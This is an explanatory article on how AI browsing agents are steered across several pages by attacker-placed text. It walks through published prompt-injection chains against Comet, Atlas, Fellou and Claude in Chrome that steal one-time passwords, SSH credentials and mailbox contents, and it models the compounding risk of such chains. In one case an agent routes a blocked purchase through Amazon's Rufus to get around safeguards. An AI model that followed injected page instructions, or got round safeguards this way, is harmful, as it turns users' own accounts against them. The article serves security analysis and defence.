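# Navigation chains in AI browsing agents and their security risks

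## What a navigation chain is

An AI browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves from site to site until it has finished a task such as comparing prices or booking a repair. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is one such agent, and in 2025 Google previewed another for Gemini in Chrome. Almost any task worth delegating involves several pages, and the sequence of moves the agent makes between them is a navigation chain. Most chains are harmless, but a chain becomes a security problem when an attacker uses text or links on a page the agent reads to control where it goes next, and perhaps where it goes after that.

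### How an agent gets from one page to the next

Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers who build browsing agents, describes a four-step loop. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns one proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, some keystrokes, or a "navigate" command with an address. The program carries out the action in the browser, first asking the user if a safety check requires it. Then it takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the current address, and the model proposes the next action. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls this a sense-plan-act loop and contrasts it with a chatbot, which only produces text. The paper also notes that many agents work from the page's underlying code instead of a screenshot. Such an agent can take in text that never appears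 on a human's screen.

The model does not choose from the current page alone. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap*, write each choice as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid g,\ h_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the page now in view, and $h_{t-1}$ is the interaction history (earlier pages, earlier actions and the model's own notes). *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula but adds a term for the private details that the user supplied with the task. The history matters most for chains, because text that the agent read on its second page is still part of $h$ when it chooses a link on its sixth, unless the software has trimmed it.

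A web address (URL) identifies a page and the server that holds it. A redirect is a reply from a server, or a command in a page's code, that sends the browser to a different address without a click. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and that the browser sends back on later visits. Sites use cookies to recognise a user who has already signed in, and the user has a logged-in session for as long as the site recognises them. An agent that works inside the user's browser can use those sessions, so it may be able to open the user's mail without the password. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port in an address. Browsers use origins to tell sites apart and to enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading data belonging to another.

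Indirect prompt injection is text in outside content that a model follows as if its user had written it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker leaving instructions in a page or document, and the model following them once the agent retrieves that content. The user's request and the attacker's text both reach the model as input to the same decision. Developers train models to favour the request, but *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) still calls a planning model inherently vulnerable if it reads untrusted pages. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says developers cannot solve this problem once and move on. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) concludes that text meant to interfere with language models is already present on the web.

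### Hops, chains and who settles the destination

A navigation chain is a sequence of hops within one task, where a hop is the agent's move from one page to another. The agent makes a hop when it clicks a link, types an address, or submits a form that loads something new. Scrolling and opening a menu don't count as hops. If the browser goes through three redirects before reaching a page the agent can read, that is still one hop, because the model made no choice in between.

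An attacker-chosen navigation is a hop whose destination an attacker determined through content they wrote or placed. The definition depends on how that address came to be the next one, so a hop can qualify even if the agent had good reasons to leave the page and the user wanted it to. An address can become the next destination in at least six ways.

| What settles the destination | How it works | Is the hop attacker-chosen? |
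|---|---|---|
| The user | The user names a site or pastes a link | No, even if the site turns out to be hostile |
| The agent's own plan | The model recalls an address or picks one of a site's ordinary links | No, unless attacker text from an earlier page supplied the idea |
| An instruction on the page | Text directs the agent to an address | Yes, if the attacker wrote the text |
| A deceptive link | The label promises one thing and the address leads to another | Yes, if the attacker placed the link |
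| A redirect or script | The server or the page's code moves the browser without a click | Yes, if the attacker controls the server or the code |
| A search ranking | The agent opens a result near the top | Yes, if the attacker built the page to rise for such queries |

Browser makers classify navigations differently. Parker distinguishes between a planner navigating to a new origin, the model composing an address itself, and a page navigating on its own. These are sensible categories for deciding where in the software to put a check, but they don't identify who chose the destination. For example, a planner may pick a link on a well-known site because a stranger's comment there recommended it, and the hop will look like the agent's own choice in the browser's records.

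An agent can even click a different element from the one it said it would. Many agents refer to the buttons and links on a page by identifiers that they assign in order of appearance, so an attacker can predict them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes how forged page data that exploits these identifiers can make an agent click whatever element the attacker picked, and reports that Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser were vulnerable. The forged text only has to look like part of the page's structure, so the attack can work without including a command.

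### An invented example

Suppose a user's dishwasher shows a fault code. The user asks the agent to check whether the repair is under warranty and, if so, to book a visit. They give the agent their name, home address and login for the manufacturer's customer account. The agent is not yet signed in anywhere.

The agent starts on page A, the manufacturer's genuine support article about the fault, which links to the owners' forum "for other customers' experience with this code". The agent follows the link to page B, a forum thread on the manufacturer's own site. Among a dozen ordinary replies is one saying that a service partner now handles warranty repairs for this model, with a link to page C. The agent follows it to a neat site in the manufacturer's colours, with a short text saying that the fault is covered and a button for booking a visit. The button leads to page D, a form asking for name,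 address, preferred date and, "to confirm the purchase", the customer account login. The agent fills in the form and tells the user that the visit is booked.

The attacker wrote the reply on page B and owns pages C and D. The chain has three hops. The manufacturer determined the hop from A to B, and the attacker determined the other two. The attacker first gains influence on page B, when the reply enters the interaction history and the agent is still on a reputable site. Harm first becomes possible on page C, because anything the agent types or sends from then on goes to the attacker's server. The harm occurs on page D. Someone checking whether each hop served the user's task would have said yes every time, because the support article leads to a forum, the forum to a repair service, and the repair service to a booking form.

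Guo and colleagues built the last part of such a chain in a laboratory. They cloned real web pages and added a popup that made signing in look necessary to continue. The popup linked to a login page they controlled, and they requested private data only on that page. Although they wrote the attack text without any knowledge of the user's task, agents handed over sensitive information in 86% of cases on average across the models they tried. This figure covers only agents that had already reached the altered page. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would get there, which is the hop from B to C in the example.

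### What sets a chain apart

In a single-page injection, the whole attack happens on one site. For example, a review on a shopping site contains an instruction, and the agent obeys it on that same site. Much of the early research studied attacks of this kind. Syros and colleagues point out that WASP, an earlier benchmark for attacks on web agents, places one handwritten injection at one hand-picked spot, and that the widely used WebArena test environment consists of separate applications that do not interact. An agent in WebArena cannot carry anything from a forum to a mailbox, so its results could hardly have included a chain across services. Syros and colleagues ran their own tests in The Zoo, a simulated web where agents can move between email, social networks and shops.

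A chain also lets an attacker spread the attack across several pages, so that no single page contains all of it. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the text on the starting page is only a navigation hint. A later page presents the attacker's goal as a precondition for the user's goal. Only the last planted text asks for the harmful action. It then sends the agent back to finish the original task, so the user still gets the result they asked for.

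In a navigation chain, a model reads each page and chooses the next step based on what it has just read. Ordinary redirect chains, which are older than AI and mostly harmless, involve no model. When a user opens a shortened link or an advertisement, the browser may mechanically follow several redirects before a page loads. An attacker may also use redirects within a navigation chain to hide the real destination of a single hop.

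A closer comparison is a conversation that misleads a model over several turns, where each step also looks acceptable given the steps before it. The attacker in such a conversation is the user, who usually wants an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. In a navigation chain, the user is honest and may have written only one sentence at the start. The hostile text arrives as page content, and each hop changes both the model's input and the site the agent is on, and therefore what the agent can see and do there.

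### Hard cases

A task may require a link that the user never mentioned. Suppose a user asks an agent to release a parcel from customs, and the courier's page leads to a broker's page where the duty is payable. A third party chose the destination and the next step is a payment, but the whole chain is legitimate. If the courier's page were forged, the hops would look the same. The definition distinguishes the two cases by who wrote the page, which the agent usually can't check. "Attacker-chosen" is therefore a label for an analyst who knows who wrote what, while a browser has to rely on proxies, such as whether the new site seems relevant to the task. A hop can be attacker-chosen even if its destination isn't hostile, as when a forged courier page sends the agent to the user's real bank, where the user is already logged in.

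A page on a trusted site can contain a hostile comment, so trust has to be judged for units smaller than a page. In the example, the forum's owner did nothing wrong, and no attacker led the agent there. *MUZZLE* assumes an attacker with no more than ordinary user privileges, who can write comments, profile pages and messages. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) runs its tests on replicas of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork because these sites have many places where strangers can write. Parker adds iframes, which display material from someone else's server within a page. An attacker-chosen hop may also stay within the trusted site and cross no origin, for instance when a comment sends the agent from a product page to the account settings.

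Planted search results are harder to classify because no one directs the agent to a particular page. The agent types a query, the search engine ranks the results, and the agent opens one. But some pages exist only to be found this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes two real campaigns. In one, the attacker filled a site with keywords about a nonexistent Python library so that an agent looking for help with installation errors would find it. Hidden text on the site presented a three-dollar payment for a licence key as the routine fix. The other site imitated DeBank, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. If the agent opened a page because the attacker's keywords raised its ranking, the attacker chose the destination and the hop counts as part of a navigation chain. The attacker has less control than with a planted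 link, because keywords can only make a visit more likely.

Agents' behavior after the visit varies. Zscaler ran the payment scam against its own test agent with 26 different models, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when the official site was also in view. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it saw the fake alone. Zscaler, which sells protection against such attacks, did not establish in its report that any customer's agent fell for either site.

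An attacker can use an existing page instead of building a new one. The trade outlet Search Engine Land reports on an attack named WARP, in which the attacker adds text to a page that agents already tend to retrieve, such as a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article. Research agents run many related searches for one request, and the same user-written pages appear repeatedly. The agent would have opened the page anyway, so under the definition the hop to it is not attacker-chosen; only a hop caused by the added text would be.

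Finally, a page can deceive an agent without giving it any instructions. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the search results that 13 models received and checked whether the final answer recommended the attacker's product. Hidden instructions addressed to the agent succeeded 0.3% of the time on average. Several planted sources that seemed to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time, and a forged authority cited by other planted pages succeeded 37.2% of the time. Over all attack types, the success rate ranged from zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment assumed that the planted pages would rank, and it measured recommendations, not hops. But a recommendation can lead to an action. When asked which add-on an agent should install, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented ones in 17 of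 18 cases.

Gemini 3 Flash almost never followed the hidden instructions in that study (2.3%), yet it paid in Zscaler's test. The most likely explanation is that Zscaler's scam presented the payment as the normal way to clear an error instead of simply commanding it. Apparent agreement between sources also seems to mislead agents. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten search agents against increasingly persuasive planted pages and found that they were worse at recognising bad evidence once several sources appeared to corroborate it. Prompts that urged caution made the agents verify more, but rarely led them to drop a false claim they had already accepted.

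If such a page leads the agent to click a link, the attacker has chosen the hop, but no injection in the strict sense took place because the page gave no instruction. An injection can also occur without a hop, as with the hostile review that does its damage on a single page. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports a similar division between traps that plant instructions and traps that influence an agent's reasoning through framing. A co-author of the study it covers says that traps can be chained.

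*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the purest case of a chain without instructions. The researchers inserted fake papers into a real citation network so that following the references led the agent around in a circle of two, three or five hops. The agent was not told to go anywhere and did not have to believe anything false. It only had to follow references, which was its job. GPT-4o entered the trap in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Because the test used 2024 models on a citation network, these percentages are of little use for judging current agents on the live web. Llama-3-70B's low rate of 5.6% is also misleading, because the model followed references in only eight runs and entered the trap in seven of them.

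## Chains demonstrated against commercial AI browsers

Most evidence about commercial AI browsers comes from security researchers, who have published several working chains since August 2025. These chains are short, usually two to four attacker-chosen hops, and they reach accounts that the user is signed in to. The researchers played both attacker and victim in each demonstration, so the results show that an attack can work but provide very little evidence of how often it would work on a stranger.

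### From a Reddit comment to a mailbox

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack on Comet, the AI browser made by Perplexity. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and is building an agent of its own called Leo. In their demonstration the user opens a Reddit post and presses the button that asks Comet for a summary. One comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag, contains instructions for the agent, which then makes four hops:

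1. It goes from Reddit to the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the user's email address there.
2. It opens a Perplexity login page at a variant of the usual address. The browser treats this variant as a different site, so the user's existing login doesn't apply. The agent enters the email address, and Perplexity emails a one-time password.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the password.
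4. It returns to Reddit and posts the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

With those two items the attacker can take over the user's Perplexity account. The user does nothing after pressing the button.

Every page in this chain belongs to a reputable company, so blocking known hostile sites would not have stopped the attack. The attacker needs only a Reddit account, not a server, and collects the stolen data from a public thread. However, summarising a page that is already open takes no hops, so any hop should have looked suspicious. Chaikin and Sahib similarly ask whether a browser needs access to email to summarise a Reddit discussion. The invented dishwasher chain would be much harder to catch this way because each hop suits the task.

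Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity put in a first fix two days later. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave disclosed it publicly a week later. Brave later added that more testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again.

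### When a visit is enough

An attack on Fellou, a smaller AI browser, only needed the user to ask the assistant to go to a website, whereas in the Comet attack the user asked the assistant to read the page. Chaikin and Sahib found in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Fellou sent the page's visible text to its model with the user's request, in a way that let the page override the request. Fellou was somewhat resistant to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted, so the attack could use text that a person watching the screen could have read.

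The user chooses the first hop here, so it is not attacker-chosen under the definition, even though the destination is hostile. The attacker gains control over the hops that follow. In their write-up, Chaikin and Sahib describe these only as malicious use of the browser's tools, so Fellou is better evidence of how a chain can begin than of where it can lead. Fellou's model received the page text even when the user only asked to open the site, which a user may think of as a smaller request than asking the browser to read the site and act on it.

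Brave reported the problem to Fellou on 20 August 2025 and published it two months later. Its timeline lists no reply and no fix.

### A puzzle that ends in a code repository

In June 2026, the security firm LayerX published a test of six products called BioShocking. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists the products as five browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that all six copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

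The chain starts on the attacker's own page, which presents a puzzle that rewards wrong answers. Once the agent has accepted that the usual rules don't hold, the page tells it to open another address on the same site and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects to a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service where the user is signed in with a work account. The agent copies SSH credentials, which give access to remote machines, and sends them to the attacker as the last step of the puzzle. None of the six products flagged this as a breach of its rules.

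This chain has two hops under the definition used here, because the redirect and the arrival at GitHub count as one. The model requested an address on the attacker's site, and the attacker's server redirected the request to GitHub. The redirect still matters because a browser that checked only the requested address would have missed the change of site.

LayerX says that an agent's safety limits depend on it treating its surroundings as real, and that they stop working when a page persuades it that it is inside a fiction. This may be right, but Mascellino mentions no test in which a page made the same request without the puzzle, so it is hard to say how much the puzzle contributed. The set-up also helped the attacker. The testers asked the agents to solve the puzzle, so the chain began on the hostile page, and the mock repository held the credentials in plain text. LayerX warns that the redirect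 could lead to any site where the user is signed in. This follows from the mechanism, although the published demonstration went to only one site.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Perplexity closed the report without acting. Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX says failed, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not answer. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reported that most of the six products were still vulnerable when the findings came out.

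### From a newsletter to everyone in WhatsApp

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated a chain against Atlas at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the link leads to a newsletter page containing hidden instructions for the agent. Following them, Atlas opens WhatsApp Web, where the user is signed in, and sends the same message to every contact. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* adds that the agent first reads the contact list and that the message is a phishing message. WhatsApp's encryption remained intact, since the agent used the service as the account's owner would.

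The first hop follows the user's request, but the attacker chose its destination by placing the link under someone else's popular post. Only the second hop departs from the task, and by then the agent has read a page that presents the detour as part of signing up. In what Zenity calls "intent collision," the agent merges the injected instructions with the user's real request and carries out both as one job. The hidden text also claimed that the agent was working in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users, which resembles LayerX's game.

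The message asks each contact to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack can spread. It spreads easily at first because the phishing message reaches every contact at once from a friend's real account. The attack would repeat only if a contact gave the link to their own vulnerable agent. Neither Gulf News nor SecurityWeek reports that this happened.

In a second experiment, Zenity steered Atlas to the user's Amazon account, where it added a tablet to the cart and entered the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards, which covered Atlas's own clicks, stopped it from completing the purchase. The attacker got around them by having Atlas prompt Rufus, Amazon's built-in shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so, although the attacker had injected no text into Rufus directly.

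Zenity told OpenAI about both attacks in January 2026. OpenAI replied that prompt injection is an active research area, that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year, and that the same protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. In August, however, SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched. Both can be true if OpenAI made Atlas harder to attack in general without blocking these attacks. Zenity's researchers said Atlas had the strongest protections of the tools they tested.

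OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 and, before Zenity's talk, announced that it would discontinue the browser on 9 August 2026, days after the conference. It is moving users to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and to browsing features in its desktop app. OpenAI still offers an agent that works across the user's open sessions, but someone would have to repeat the test on the newer products to know whether the WhatsApp chain works there.

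### Starting from an invitation or an email

In March 2026, Zenity published a chain against Comet that starts with a calendar invitation that looks like an ordinary meeting request. When the user asks the agent to accept it, hidden instructions in the invitation direct the agent to a site the attacker controls, which contains a second set of instructions. Following these, the agent opens files on the user's computer and sends their contents out as part of an ordinary page load. Zenity's own summary, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, describes a variant that uses the browser extension for 1Password, a password manager. If the extension is unlocked, the attacker can take over the whole vault and lock the user out, while the meeting appears in the calendar as requested.

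Channel Insider's *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers* reports that Perplexity addressed the underlying problem before Zenity went public, and 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser. Zenity says that Perplexity put a hard block on the agent's access to local files, and that Zenity's researchers then bypassed it twice. Brave had a similar experience in 2025, when the vendor closed the route that the researchers had demonstrated and they found another.

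Zenity demonstrated an attack on Claude in Chrome that starts with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of recent messages, the instructions lead the agent to run the attacker's code inside the pages it has open. In the demonstration, the code copied the contents of the Gmail inbox and shared the user's Google Drive with the attacker. To take over the user's Slack and X accounts, the attacker started a sign-in or a password reset and had the agent watch Gmail for the verification codes. Brave's Comet chain used the mailbox in the same way, because a mailbox receives the codes that open many other accounts. The Claude attack worked even in the mode where the agent asks before acting. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity reported the flaw in December 2025 and January 2026, the reports were classified as "informative", and the flaw was still unpatched in August.

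Four of these chains are specific enough to compare.

| Chain | Attacker-chosen hops | Where the agent read hostile text | What reached the attacker, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, from Reddit | 4 | One Reddit comment | Email address and one-time password, in a public reply |
| Six products, from a puzzle | 2 | The attacker's puzzle page | SSH credentials, returned to the attacker's page |
| Atlas, from X | 2 | The newsletter page | Use of the victim's WhatsApp account to message every contact |
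| Comet, from a calendar | At least 2 | The invitation, then the attacker's site | Contents of local files, in a page load |

The number of hops in a chain can differ from the number of successful injections it needs. In the Reddit chain, one comment held the whole plan, so a single successful injection was enough for four hops. In the calendar chain, the invitation did little more than get the agent to a second page, where the attacker had room for longer instructions, so the attack needed two successful injections. Estimating how risk grows with each page requires knowing which kind of chain is involved.

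The companies that reported these attacks also had a commercial interest in them. Zenity and LayerX sell security products, and Brave competes with Perplexity. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* quotes Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury as saying "This is not a bug we can patch away." He may well be right, but his company sells protection against such attacks, and its page on the flaws ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. These interests are more of a reason to doubt the companies' strong language than their findings. Perplexity and OpenAI changed their products in response to some of the reports, which is good evidence that those attacks worked.

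### Tests by academic researchers

Two academic papers examined more than single exploits. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and examined what each browser would then let the agent do. They built test websites and checked by hand which content each agent could read and what it could do on a page.

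| Browser | Reads embedded content from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page gives the instruction | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission | No |
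| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An agent in any of the first four rows can read one site's content and type it into another site's form, which the same-origin policy forbids scripts to do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in these browsers the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. On Atlas, they showed that an outer page could steal content from a site embedded in it, and that an embedded frame could steal content from the page around it. Modern sites often block other sites from embedding their private pages, which limits the first attack. The second is more worrying because it would let a malicious advertisement read the page on which it appears.

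Neither version is a navigation chain, because both sites are already on the screen and no hop is involved. Both versions do show that the agent carries data across a boundary that the browser enforces for everything else, and the chains above depend on this. The paper's second attack concept, in which a hostile site gets the agent to submit a form on another site, is closer to the WhatsApp case.

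In the test behind the page-instructions column, the user told the agent to do what the page said, and only Atlas complied without asking for permission. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused, relying on their models' guardrails. The Zenity results suggest that a better-written injection might have succeeded against at least some of these products. OpenAI declined the report, saying it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, and Anthropic did not reply. According to the University of Washington, gifts from Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the safer ones, paid for part of the research.

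The results for Edge also show how quickly such findings can become outdated. Early in 2026, Copilot responded to the researchers that it could not interact with elements on a page. By August, Zenity had reported using the agent in Edge to corrupt a database through a tool running on the victim's machine. Microsoft may have added the ability in between, or the two teams may have tested different modes. Either way, the "No" entries in the table cover only a few weeks that winter.

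*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that research on agentic browsers has concentrated on prompt injection and neglected the older tricks that websites play on people. The paper lists 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models, and implements 18 of them. It finds that 10 known web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once untrusted pages influence an agent. To check whether the problem was limited to one model, the researchers repeated 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors, and they worked again.

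The paper treats the agent as a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party. An agent that can't tell a step in its task from a trap will click through the trap with its user's permissions. A filter for injected commands would therefore cover only part of the problem. Reproduction on four models is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often a given browser would fall for a given page.

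### Injected text on the public web

Researchers ran all the attacks described so far. To find out what real attackers were doing, Google searched the public web for injected text and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. The team searched for phrases typical of known injections, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. Much of the text found in the phrase search was harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

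Most of the genuine injections Google found were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, notes from site owners about how to summarise their pages, text that promoted a business over its competitors, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number tried to extract data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on the reader's machine. Google judged these extraction and deletion attempts unsophisticated and thought that many came from individuals running experiments. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

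The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count for that category, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. A crawl also shows only that the text exists, not whether an agent ever read or obeyed it.

In one of Google's examples, a site operator who wanted to keep AI systems out added text luring them to a separate page, which never finishes loading because it sends an endless stream of text. This counts as an attacker-chosen navigation on the live web under the definition, although its purpose is to waste the visitor's resources. The two campaigns that Zscaler documented more closely resemble the laboratory chains, though Zscaler confirmed no victims.

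The lack of confirmed victims is some evidence that these chains were still rare in early 2026, but attacks could have gone undetected. Google's search relied on known phrases and would miss a page that misleads an agent without commanding it. The archive also leaves out most social media, including X, where Zenity's attack on Atlas began. Victims might not notice an attack either. In the calendar attack, the agent accepted the meeting as the user had requested, and the theft happened inside sessions that the user had opened. Google attributes the low sophistication partly to economics, because injections were difficult to write and hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action. It expects the number and quality of attempts to rise as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

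## How risk adds up over successive pages

An agent that opens twenty pages for one task gives attackers twenty chances to compromise it, but an attack that takes five actions can fail at any of them. People call both effects "compounding". Because the first raises the risk and the second lowers it, a longer chain isn't obviously riskier.

### Two formulas

Suppose that each page the agent reads has the same chance $p$ of injecting it successfully, and that what happens on one page has no bearing on the next. The agent gets through $n$ pages unharmed with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one successful injection is

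$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1% and 20 pages, the chance that at least one page succeeds is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. This is slightly less than 20% because some runs would include more than one successful page but count only once. At 0.1% per page, the chance over 20 pages is 2%, and at 5% it is 64%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages will interrupt about 18% of 20-page tasks.

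A successful injection is usually only the start of the attacker's plan. If the plan has $m$ steps and all of them must work, its chance of success is the product

$$P(\text{all steps}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that step $i$ works once the earlier steps have worked. Five steps at 80% each give $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Ten such steps give 11%, while five steps at 95% give 77%.

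Multiplying the two results gives a rough overall risk, assuming that the attacker gets only one go at the plan. With $p$ = 1%, it looks like this:

| Pages the agent reads | 2 steps at 80% | 5 steps at 80% | 10 steps at 80% | 10 steps at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 11.7% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 20.8% | 6.8% | 38.0% |

The attacker's chance of success rises with the number of pages in the user's task and falls with the number of steps in the attack. If each page has a 1% chance of containing an injection, doubling a task from 20 to 40 pages raises the chance of at least one injection from 18% to 33%. Three extra attack steps would more than cancel that increase if the agent completes each step 80% of the time, but it would take twelve if the agent completes each step 95% of the time. Extra steps therefore protect the user much less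 when the agent is reliable. Extra pages add little risk once the chance per page, $p$, is high. At 20% per page, the chance of at least one injection is already 99% after 20 pages, so only the attacker's steps can still change the total risk much.

Even when the user's task is long, an attacker can plant a two-step attack and wait for agents that read a lot of pages. Most of the chains that researchers demonstrated against commercial browsers were short ones like this.

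Needing a second injection can reduce an attack's chance of success far more than needing extra hops. Suppose an injection works 10% of the time and a hijacked agent completes each hop 95% of the time. A chain with four hops and one injection, like the Reddit attack on Comet, would succeed about 8% of the time. A chain with two hops and two injections, like the calendar attack, would succeed about 0.9% of the time. The 0.9% figure is probably too low, because an agent that has just followed one injection may be more likely to follow another.

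### The argument that more pages mean more risk

The usual argument has three premises: any page may be hostile, each hostile page has some chance of hijacking the agent, and these chances are independent. If all three hold, risk rises with every page as the first formula describes. The per-page chance $p$ is the share of pages that are hostile multiplied by the chance that a hostile page succeeds.

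Any page that strangers can write to may be hostile, but nobody has a good estimate of how many pages are. Google's search of the public web found malicious injections but didn't give a count. If one page in 1,000 were hostile and each hostile page succeeded 5% of the time, a 20-page task would carry a risk of about 0.1%. At the same success rate, one page in five would have to be hostile to reach the 1% risk per page in the worked example. The 18% therefore illustrates the arithmetic and isn't an estimate for the web today. A 0.1% risk per task still matters to a company with many users, because the chance of at least one successful attack over 1,000 such tasks is 63%.

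Hostile pages also aren't distributed at random, because attackers can add text to pages that agents already tend to read. Once an attacker has chosen one of the agent's hops, the page it leads to is likely to be hostile too. A single value of $p$ for the whole chain can't represent this, since the chance is low on most pages and jumps after the first successful attack.

The best public figures on the chance that a hostile page succeeds come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a browser test with 129 environments and ten attack attempts in each. Anthropic chose environments where the model always encounters the attack, so the results don't measure how common hostile pages are. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.8, 3.70%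 against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. With "auto mode", which screens incoming content and blocks dangerous actions, no attempt succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. That is a very good result, but it is statistically compatible with about 2% of such environments being vulnerable.

These rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports coding tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 19.47%. Over 20 hostile pages, the formula gives a 6% chance of at least one successful attack at the first rate and 99% at the second. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's set-up highly permissive because it trains on the same 40 scenarios it then attacks. Coding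 tests are also only a loose guide to browsing. Even so, a per-page rate measured with one set of attacks can be wrong by a factor of more than 60 for another.

The risk also depends on the environment. The trade outlet VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. A browsing agent that works from screenshots is closer to the graphical case.

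### Testing independence on repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, the success rate after one try determines the rate after ten or a hundred. Several benchmarks report rates for both single and repeated tries, so readers can check whether independence holds.

Anthropic describes a benchmark used to test Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan took attacks from a public competition, kept those that worked on several models, and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. The table compares these and other published results with the formula. None of the models had extra safeguards, except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol, which Gray Swan tested through its public service, which may include some.

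| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, competition attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
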